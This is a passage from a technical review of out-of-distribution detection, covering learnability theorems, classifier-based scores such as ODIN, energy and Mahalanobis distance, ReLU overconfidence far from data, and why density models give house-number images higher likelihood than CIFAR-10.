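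The same method needs far more cells in ten dimensions, even for uniform data in a cube of side 1. The number depends on how the developer measures the gap. If the gap means a difference of more than 0.1 in at least one coordinate, the method needs 10^10 cells. If it means straight-line distance, the cells have to be smaller, and the method needs about 10^15.

| Familiar inputs | Examples that are enough for 1% expected false alarms | Examples that are certainly necessary |
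|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 44 | 24 |
| Ten dimensions, gap in one coordinate | 46 billion | 9.7 million |
| Ten dimensions, straight-line gap | about 5 × 10^15 | 3.9 billion |

The figure for ten dimensions in the last column is 99% of the cube's volume divided by the volume of one ball. These figures assume that the data fill the cube. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so fewer cells matter than we would expect from the dimension, but we can't calculate how many from the assumption of a gap.

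The calculation also relies on familiar inputs fitting inside a region of known size. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is uniformly learnable with a known gap and a known bound on size, but only non-uniformly learnable with a gap and no bound. They derive this limit from a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learner succeeds on every problem.

The proof takes 3n inputs and a set of domains in which any 2n of them can be familiar and the other n unfamiliar. After n training examples, at least half of the familiar inputs are still unseen, and the algorithm can't distinguish them from the unfamiliar ones. If α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar, its expected error rate in the worst case is at least α or (1 − α)/2, whichever is smaller. When α is 10%, this minimum is also 10%, which is no better than accepting everything. A gap of 0.1 between familiar and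 unfamiliar inputs does not prevent this, because the 3n inputs can be numbers spaced 0.2 apart along an endless line. The non-uniform algorithm avoids the problem because it doesn't fix a sample size in advance.

### Smooth densities and convex shapes

Assuming a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs rules out the near-OOD cases in which the two come arbitrarily close. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a smoothness assumption can replace the gap. They assume Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a density f changes with distance: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ.

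If the unfamiliar density is smooth and its support is disjoint from that of the familiar density, it is zero wherever familiar inputs occur and low nearby. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the unfamiliar density can rise by at most 2 per unit of distance. Between 1 and 1.1, the unfamiliar density reaches at most 0.2, so at most 1% of unfamiliar inputs lie there. The same bound holds between -0.1 and 0. A detector that accepts any input within 0.1 of a familiar one therefore misses at most 2% of unfamiliar inputs, and halving that radius lowers the bound to 0.5%.

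If the familiar density is smooth instead, few familiar inputs lie close to unfamiliar ones. The algorithm then divides the space into small cells and accepts inputs that fall in cells with enough training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that common distributions such as the Gaussian are smooth enough. But a Gaussian's support is the whole space, so if the familiar data were exactly Gaussian, no unfamiliar distribution could have a disjoint support.

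Another natural assumption is that the familiar support is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest convex region around the training examples, called their convex hull, then contains no unfamiliar inputs. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest, and detection is uniformly learnable.

In two dimensions the method can fail completely. One example is a disc with nearly all of the familiar probability spread along its edge and a small remainder ε inside. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at the sampled points. A new input on the edge almost surely falls between those points, outside the polygon, so the detector accepts at most a share ε of familiar inputs however many examples it has. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other algorithm can succeed on all such domains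 either, even non-uniformly.

If the familiar distribution must have a density, it can't put any probability on the edge, because the edge has no area. The hull therefore covers almost all of the probability once the sample is large enough. But the probability can be concentrated in a very thin ring. With 100 evenly spaced examples on a circle of radius 1, the hull is a polygon whose sides come within 0.0005 of the circle. If the ring is a millionth wide, more than 99% of it lies outside the polygon. The hull of a larger sample would cover most of this ring, but a thinner ring would need a still larger sample, so detection is non-uniformly but not uniformly learnable.

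| Assumption besides disjoint supports | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the domain | Learnable with one sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known gap | Yes | If the familiar support has a known size limit |
| Known smoothness of either density | Yes | If the familiar support has a known size limit |
| Convex familiar support, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex familiar support and a familiar density | Yes | No, even with a size limit |

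### Knowing the form of the familiar data

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, drop disjoint supports and assume a particular form for the familiar data. Each of k equally common classes is a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape. Let d_i be an input's distance from the centre of class i, measured relative to the cloud's spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Their score is

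log [exp(−d_1²/2) + … + exp(−d_k²/2)].

This score equals the logarithm of the familiar density plus a constant, so setting a threshold on it is equivalent to setting one on the density, which Morteza and Li define as the ideal detector. The equivalence does not determine how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses. To study that, they assume that unfamiliar inputs form another Gaussian cloud of the same shape, and they prove that its average score, before taking the logarithm, shrinks to zero as the cloud moves away from all the classes.

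More classes make detection harder. Morteza and Li analyse a case in which the class centres all lie at distance r from the centre of the unfamiliar inputs, in perpendicular directions. At r = 4, their formula gives familiar inputs a higher average score than unfamiliar ones when there are ten classes, but a lower one when there are 56 or more, because each unfamiliar input lies at a moderate distance from many classes. Their simulations also show more misses as the number of dimensions rises.

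The theory brought little gain on real images. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, as the familiar data, the score based on the theory had an FPR@95 of 57.03%, against 57.01% for an older score that uses only the distance to the nearest class centre. Morteza and Li explain that the two scores are nearly the same by construction. An energy score did worse than the theory-based score on CIFAR-100, at 73.60%, but better on CIFAR-10, at 33.01% against 37.21%.

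A developer may know the possible shapes of the familiar region without knowing the distribution inside it. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a category from positive examples alone, and they note that OOD detection can take this form. The standard algorithm, which is much like Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure, accepts an input only if it lies in every permitted shape that contains all the examples. This gives uniform learnability exactly when the collection of all intersections of permitted shapes has a finite VC dimension.

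Boxes with sides parallel to the axes pass this test, since the intersection of two boxes is another box. Learning them also takes far less data than learning balls. In ten dimensions, a new familiar input falls outside the smallest box around n examples only if it is the lowest or highest of all n + 1 inputs in some coordinate. This happens with probability at most 20/(n + 1), so 1,999 examples keep the expected false-alarm rate to at most 1%, whatever the distribution inside the box. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, fail the test because their intersections include polygons with any number of corners.

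Ben-David and colleagues mainly study detectors that must themselves have one of the permitted shapes. Suppose the category is {1}, {2} or {1, 2, i} for some unknown i above 2, and the examples are all 1s and 2s, with many of each. The cautious answer, {1, 2}, is not permitted. The algorithm can still succeed by adding a third number chosen at random from a long list, because it is then unlikely to add any particular unfamiliar number. This approach does not work for every set of shapes, and they construct one with a VC dimension of 1 for which detectors of the permitted shapes are not even non-uniformly learnable.

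### Adding unlabelled inputs

Half-planes become learnable if the developer has a second sample. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, add unlabelled examples from a reference distribution, which must cover the inputs that the detector will meet but need not match their distribution. In the simplest version, no region may be more probable in use than in the reference by more than a known factor. An even mix of real inputs and junk satisfies this with a factor of 2. Every set of shapes with a finite VC dimension is then learnable, and the sample size in their main theorem grows with the square of the factor. The coverage requirement is weaker than the density condition of Fang and colleagues, which bounds the ratio from both sides, but the developer must still include every kind of unfamiliar input in the reference.

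Inputs collected in use meet that requirement if conditions stay the same. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, consider a developer who has familiar examples and an unlabelled sample that may contain some unfamiliar ones. They train a classifier to separate the two samples while holding false alarms at a chosen rate. Although most of the unlabelled sample may be familiar, this works because, if a share π of it is unfamiliar,

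mixture density / familiar density = (1 − π) + π · (unfamiliar density / familiar density).

The two ratios rise and fall together, so they rank inputs in the same order. Ranking by the ratio on the right is the best possible way to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Scott and Blanchard state in *Novelty Detection*, an earlier version of the work, that the resulting detectors are optimal given enough data, whatever the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs.

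The method also helps in the earlier example of overlap, where familiar inputs range from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. If 10% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs are unfamiliar, about 4,500 inputs fall below 0.5, about 5,000 between 0.5 and 1, and about 500 above 1. Familiar inputs alone would split evenly between the two halves of their range, so the developer can tell from the roughly 500 extra inputs in the upper half which side the unfamiliar inputs come from. The developer still can't fully separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs between 0.5 and 1, but can now find the best available ranking.

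In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to neural networks. They first train a classifier on labelled familiar images. For each unlabelled image, they compute the gradient, which describes how training on that image would change the network's weights, and subtract the average gradient for familiar images. They then find the direction in which these differences are largest overall and select the images whose differences lie far along it as candidate unfamiliar images. Finally, they train a second classifier to separate these candidates from the familiar images.

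Their theorems bound the errors of both steps if there is enough data, the classifier can fit the familiar classes almost perfectly, and the unlabelled mixture differs enough from the familiar distribution. In practice, the selection step can be inaccurate. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and pictures of textures as the unfamiliar data, it wrongly selected 3.7% of the familiar images in the mixture as unfamiliar and missed 30% of the unfamiliar ones.

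When 10% of the mixture was unfamiliar, the final detector's FPR@95 averaged 1.88% over five test sets, compared with 42.81% for the best method tested without a mixture. In each test, however, the unfamiliar images came from the same collection as those in the mixture. For example, a detector trained on a mixture containing house numbers was tested on house numbers. The result is good evidence that developers can train a detector to recognize kinds of unfamiliar input that are already arriving, but much weaker evidence that it would recognize a kind that first appears after they have collected the mixture.

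### Where the gap would come from

When the developer has no unlabelled data, Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results for gaps and smooth densities depend on constants that the developer must know in advance and can't learn from familiar examples. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the developer assumes a gap of 0.1 between familiar and unfamiliar inputs when the true gap is only 0.02. With 44 examples, the largest is typically about 0.98, so a detector that accepts anything within 0.1 of an example accepts inputs up to about 1.08. If the unfamiliar inputs are uniform from 1.02 to 1.12, the detector accepts roughly 60% of them, and a test on held-out familiar data would not reveal the problem.

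The developer could choose a smaller radius to be safe. In one dimension, a radius of 0.01 requires only 459 examples by the same cell count. In ten dimensions, however, each halving of the radius multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

The usefulness of the positive results therefore depends on whether such constants are available in practice. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites Garov and Chaudhuri, together with Fang and colleagues, as showing that detection is learnable only under restrictive conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri themselves are more optimistic. They suggest that detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but concede that their theorems don't yet explain success across varied applications.

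Garov and Chaudhuri write that a gap generally appears when familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ inherently, for example in their labels or style, or in the features of a suitably trained network. Features are the internal numbers from which a network computes its answer, and two photographs with similar pixel values can have very different features. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) supports this with a theorem. During training, the features of each familiar class can collapse towards a single point, which makes the detector's scores for familiar inputs nearly constant. If the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ by at least Δ, and familiar scores have a standard deviation σ, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a false-alarm rate of at most 4σ²/Δ², which is 4% when σ is a tenth of Δ.

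The difference Δ is an assumption in this theorem, and the inequality limits only false alarms. A detector can still miss most unfamiliar inputs when the average scores differ. For example, if familiar inputs all score 0, nine in ten unfamiliar inputs could also score 0 while the tenth scores 10, which makes the unfamiliar average 1.

Training can also remove a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses a linear classifier for two classes whose inputs differ along one direction and vary in other directions for reasons unrelated to the class. The training objective penalises large weights, so the best solution ignores every direction that doesn't help to separate the classes. An unfamiliar input can then lie 100 units from all the familiar ones in an ignored direction and still have the same features as a familiar input, so no radius in feature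 space would separate them.

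## The case for reading a classifier's confidence and features

Practitioners usually take a trained classifier, compute a score from numbers it already produces, and test whether the score separates one collection of pictures from another. They seldom try to prove that a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Computing such a score takes little computation, and it is often the only option. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the strongest networks were trained on very large datasets, some of which may not be public, so users can rarely retrain them.

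### Confidence and energy

A classifier with K classes computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f_1, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)].

The largest class probability is the baseline score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, also called the maximum softmax probability. They did not claim that it was accurate as a probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, so the AUROC was 90%. The AUROC was 95% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and pictures of scenery as the unfamiliar data. It was also 95% for a classifier of film reviews when the unfamiliar inputs were product reviews.

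The score did much worse when the shift was slight. For a program that had learned to label parts of speech in newspaper text, it reached 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. Even so, Salehi and colleagues credit the work with showing that a detector does not necessarily need a model of p(x), the distribution of the inputs.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two adjustments to this score. It first divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Suppose the classes are dog, cat, car and truck. A photograph of a dog gives the logits (10, 8, 0, 0), because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like vehicles, and an unfamiliar picture gives (7, 3, 3, 3). At T = 1, the unfamiliar picture wrongly gets the higher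 confidence, 95% against 88% for the dog. Raising T to 1,000 corrects the order, with 25.14% for the dog and 25.08% for the unfamiliar picture. At high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on the average difference between the largest logit and the others, which is 7.3 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar picture.

The other adjustment changes the picture slightly. ODIN shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence S:

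x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x)).

The gradient ∇ measures how much log S changes with each pixel. For small ε, the shift raises log S by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so the shift raises their scores more.

With a CIFAR-10 network and crops from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ODIN lowered FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Liang and colleagues had chosen T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset. Results from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that the choice of tuning images matters, although Liang and colleagues reported that it seemed unimportant. When ODIN was tuned on doctored familiar images instead, the share of house-number pictures it caught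 with one CIFAR-10 network fell from 86.6% to 40.3%. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) proposed a way to choose ε without unfamiliar images.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (5, 0, 0) and (105, 100, 100) both give a confidence of 98.7%, although the second set is far larger. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

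E(x) = −log [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)].

This energy is about −5 for the first set and −105 for the second. The detector flags inputs with high energy. In a real example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had nearly the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Across six unfamiliar test sets, the energy score lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR@95 by 18 percentage points. It raised the average AUROC by only one point, to 91.88%, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets.

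Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the familiar data because training lowers the energy of the training examples. But adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing its class probabilities or training loss, so the loss alone cannot determine any input's energy. The energy score works to the extent that ordinary training happens to give familiar images larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

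### Near certainty far from the data

Scores based on logits can fail completely on inputs far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type that combines linear operations with the function max(0, t). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

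As α grows, the inputs αx move outwards from zero in a fixed direction x. The regions are convex, so this ray cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. From then on, every logit changes linearly with α, and the one with the greatest slope outgrows the rest.

For example, suppose the logits on the final stretch are 3 + 0.2α for "dog" and 5 + 0.1α for "cat". At α = 20 they are equal, so the confidence is 50%. The confidence in "dog" then rises to 95% at α = 50 and 99.97% at α = 100, although the input has only moved further from the training data.

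The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have logits with the same linear part in the final region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. Raising the temperature divides all the slopes by the same number, so the network still becomes nearly certain, but farther out. An energy-based detector also fails if the greatest slope is positive, because the energy then falls without limit and the detector eventually rates the input as more familiar than any training example.

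The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1, which pushes most of the images outside the valid pixel range. When they moved the pixel values back into that range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images.

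Some other classifiers do become unsure far from the data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K when the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

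r² ≥ (1/γ) · log[A / log(1 + Kε)],

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once r reaches 2.64. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs closer than that. In 2018, Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

### Training on noise and on outliers

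Hein and colleagues proposed a fix for image classifiers that changes the training instead of the architecture. Half of each training batch consists of noise pictures, and a penalty discourages high confidence on them. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise picture for the variant that gets the highest confidence and penalises the confidence on that variant.

ACET lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. It also lowered FPR@95 for house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%, although the network had never trained on them. For pictures from CIFAR-100, which resemble those in CIFAR-10 much more closely, FPR@95 fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. Networks trained with ACET still use ReLU, so the theorem still applies to them, but for CIFAR-10 ACET raised the median factor needed for near certainty from 8.1 to 45.3.

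Outlier exposure uses real unfamiliar examples x′ in place of noise, and the developer trains the model to minimise

average of L(f(x), y) + λ · average of L_OE(f(x′)).

L is the ordinary loss on familiar data, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. For a classifier, L_OE typically penalises predictions on x′ that depart from equal probabilities for all classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that the resulting detector also works on unfamiliar distributions absent from the exposure set.

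Liu and colleagues tested this with 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, after removing everything that also appears in CIFAR. They also tried an energy version, which penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit and exposure inputs whose energy is below another. The table gives the average FPR@95 over the same six test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
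|---|---|---|
| Confidence, ordinary training | 51.04% | 80.41% |
| Energy, ordinary training | 33.01% | 73.60% |
| Confidence, outlier exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% |
| Energy, outlier exposure | 3.32% | 47.55% |

These are large gains, with almost no change in classification accuracy. But a collection of that size probably includes scenes and textures much like those in the test sets, so the results are better evidence about outliers a developer can roughly foresee than about entirely new ones.

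### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble averages the probabilities of M networks:

p(y|x) = [p_1(y|x) + … + p_M(y|x)] / M.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five networks on the whole dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the data. Many ensembles of decision trees instead train each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Doing this with the networks made the results worse in the paper's experiments.

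The training data push all five networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs but constrain them less on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and three networks assign 97% to "dog" for an unfamiliar picture while the other two assign 97% to "cat". The average for "dog" is 59%, so the ensemble's confidence is low even though each network's is high.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that their ensembles were more uncertain on unfamiliar examples. Their uncertainty estimates matched or beat those of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times with randomly chosen units switched off. In a small demonstration with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, combining networks improved the estimates most in regions far from the points.

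An ensemble of ReLU networks can avoid near certainty far from the training data, because each member may become certain of a different class. But the members are not guaranteed to disagree, and five networks take about five times as much compute to train and run as one.

### Distances between features

A classifier's last step can discard a lot of information. One CIFAR-10 network reduces 512 features to ten logits. Feature-based detectors therefore use the layer just before the logits and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

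Lee and colleagues did this with the Mahalanobis distance. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary together around their class averages. With φ(x) for the features of input x, the score is

M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to the features' usual spread. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 10 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 100 in the second.

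Like Morteza and Li's analysis, the score assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. If that were true, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues took this as a reason to expect such clouds in a softmax classifier, but the inference is weak because other feature distributions also lead to softmax probabilities.

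They tested a CIFAR-10 network on pictures of house numbers, setting the threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures were wrongly flagged. The plain distance caught 54.5% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 32.5% for confidence and 86.6% for ODIN. Adding an ODIN-style shift of the pixels and a weighted combination of distances from several layers raised the distance method's rate to 96.4%. Like ODIN, this version was tuned on unfamiliar images. When they tuned it on doctored familiar images instead, it caught 75.8%. The drop was larger for a CIFAR-100 network tested on pictures of scenes, from 90.9% to 56.6%.

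Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked the Gaussian assumption with a statistical test, and the features of each class failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It divides each feature vector by its length, so that z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and computes the distance from z to the k-th closest training example:

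r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

The detector flags inputs for which r_k is large, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. It resembles Garov and Chaudhuri's detector for a known gap, which accepts any input close enough to a training example. But this detector uses distances between features, and the developer sets the threshold by the false-alarm rate because the size of the gap is unknown.

Sun and colleagues compared the main scores on one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The table shows FPR@95 for two of the five unfamiliar test sets and the average over all five:

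| Score | House numbers | Scenery (Places365) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 59.66% | 62.46% | 57.67% |
| ODIN | 53.78% | 43.40% | 38.43% |
| Energy | 54.41% | 42.77% | 38.02% |
| Mahalanobis | 9.24% | 83.50% | 37.94% |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.97% | 47.84% | 29.15% |

ODIN, energy and the Mahalanobis distance have nearly the same average but make very different errors. The Mahalanobis detector missed fewer than one in ten house numbers but more than four in five pictures of scenery. A developer who chose a detector by its average would not know which result to expect on a new kind of input.

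The nearest-neighbour score improved further when Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of pictures from the same class. Its average FPR@95 fell to 11.07%, compared with 16.52% for a Mahalanobis score on the same network.

### Why the length of a feature vector matters

Müller and Hein traced many failures of the Mahalanobis distance to the length of the feature vector. Suppose 1,000 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1 around a class centre that is 10 units from zero. A typical familiar input has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the centre, because each feature adds 1 on average. A vector of zeros has a squared distance of only 100, so the detector rates it as more familiar than practically every familiar input.

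Something similar happens with plain black or single-coloured images, which cause little activity in a network and often produce short feature vectors. Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class averages and the covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. In one set of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, where failure meant an FPR@95 of 10% or more, a network failed ten with the original score and none with Mahalanobis++.

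They then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five unfamiliar datasets. The repair lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. On 30 of the networks, the repaired score was the best of the 16 scores they compared. The repair brought no improvement on three networks, two of which were trained with a recipe that already produces feature vectors of fairly regular length. Energy averaged 53.0% and plain confidence 52.7%, so energy did not have the advantage here that it had on CIFAR-10.

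Normalisation can make detection worse in the situation that Hein and colleagues analysed. Far out along a ray, the features of a ReLU network also follow a straight line. Unless they stop changing, their Mahalanobis distance from every class grows without limit, and the original detector eventually flags the input. When the features are divided by their length, they instead approach a fixed direction, which may be close to that of a familiar class.

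### Which shifts these methods detect

The best early results came from far-OOD inputs. For one CIFAR-100 network, confidence missed 95.4% of pictures of random noise, while ODIN missed 0.2%. Hein and colleagues describe low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier, and results like this suggested that a score that takes little computation could meet it for images. The results were also encouraging because the networks were trained only to tell their own classes apart, yet their logits and features also separated out many pictures of other kinds.

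Performance fell as the unfamiliar images became more similar to the familiar ones. Liang and colleagues trained three networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar data. ODIN missed 78% to 81% of the unfamiliar images, only slightly fewer than the 80% to 84% missed using confidence. Sun and colleagues' contrastive version did better on a similar problem, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, but it still missed 38.8%. Its advantage came partly from features that group familiar classes more tightly, so researchers had a reason to look for better features as well as better scores.

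## The case for modelling the density of the training data

A classifier can ignore anything that doesn't help it separate its classes. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each picture. It would be confident about any picture whose first pixel had a familiar value. A density model avoids this problem because it estimates how probable the whole input is under the training data. Training one requires neither class labels nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

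In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs with a density model. The method estimates the density p(x) of the training data and flags an input if p(x) falls below a threshold (Le Lan and Dinh, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, 2021). The idea is that a classifier has seen too few examples in low-density regions to make reliable decisions there.

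*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. The ideal score is the density of familiar inputs divided by the density of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar density is uniform, dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. For images, however, a uniform distribution is essentially visual static.

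### House numbers that score higher than the training data

By 2018, researchers had several neural networks that could estimate the density of pictures. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a picture into a short code, reconstructs it, and gives an approximate density. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network f that turns a picture x into a list of numbers of the same length. Training pushes these numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution with density p_z, and the density of the picture follows from

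log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood, the density a model gives to an input, in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN pictures averaged 2.389. Over a picture's 3,072 dimensions, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gives a typical SVHN picture about 2^3300 times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

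The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Held-out clothes averaged 2.958 bits, and handwritten digits from MNIST averaged 1.833. A model trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces, and one trained on ImageNet did the same for house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and VAEs failed in the same way when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, and when trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST. The effect is not symmetric, because a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood.

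Choi and colleagues found the problem independently. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 7.5% at detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar. Reversing the score would raise this to 92.5%, but the original score already separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, so the reversed detector would accept all the noise as familiar.

The failure seems to depend on the kind of data. Choi and colleagues also trained a VAE on normal credit card transactions, and its likelihood separated them from fraudulent ones with an AUROC of 94.6%. A classifier trained on examples of fraud reached 99.1%. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the failure as rare in tabular data.

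### High density without any samples

One explanation is that an input can have a high density even if the familiar source would almost never produce it. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is proportional to exp(−r²/2) at distance r from the origin, so it is highest at the origin. But for a random sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so r is close to √3072, or about 55.4. The standard deviation of r is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies in a thin shell far from the origin.

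The log-density at the origin is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than in the shell (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Yet samples almost never land near the origin, because the shell has far more volume. A detector that flags only low densities would accept the origin, even though it doesn't resemble any sample.

The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers lie outside it, in a region of high density. Their test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a single input, the rule is to accept x if

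|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where the entropy H is the average of −log p(x) over familiar inputs. They reported that their test, which averages over a batch, caught several of the difficult cases.

The single-input version has mixed results. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tried it with an improved PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 16% to 69% for house numbers but fell from 88% to 77% for celebrity faces. Choi and colleagues found that Glow places CIFAR-10 pictures, house numbers and faces at average distances between 42 and 54 from the origin, inside the theoretical shell. A score based on distance from that shell had an AUROC of 74.4% for house numbers and 22.9% for faces.

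Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with 100 heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so it is better by those two criteria. A run of 100 heads would still make most people suspect a different coin, but only because they can imagine one that nearly always lands heads.

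### Simple pictures get high likelihoods

House numbers are also simpler than CIFAR-10 pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues observed in 2018 that the two collections have similar average pixel values, but the values in house numbers vary less around those averages. For a restricted form of Glow, they derived an approximation that predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the network's weights. Making pictures greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood as predicted.

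In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's simplicity by how small a compressor could make its file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They also took pictures of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each picture was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

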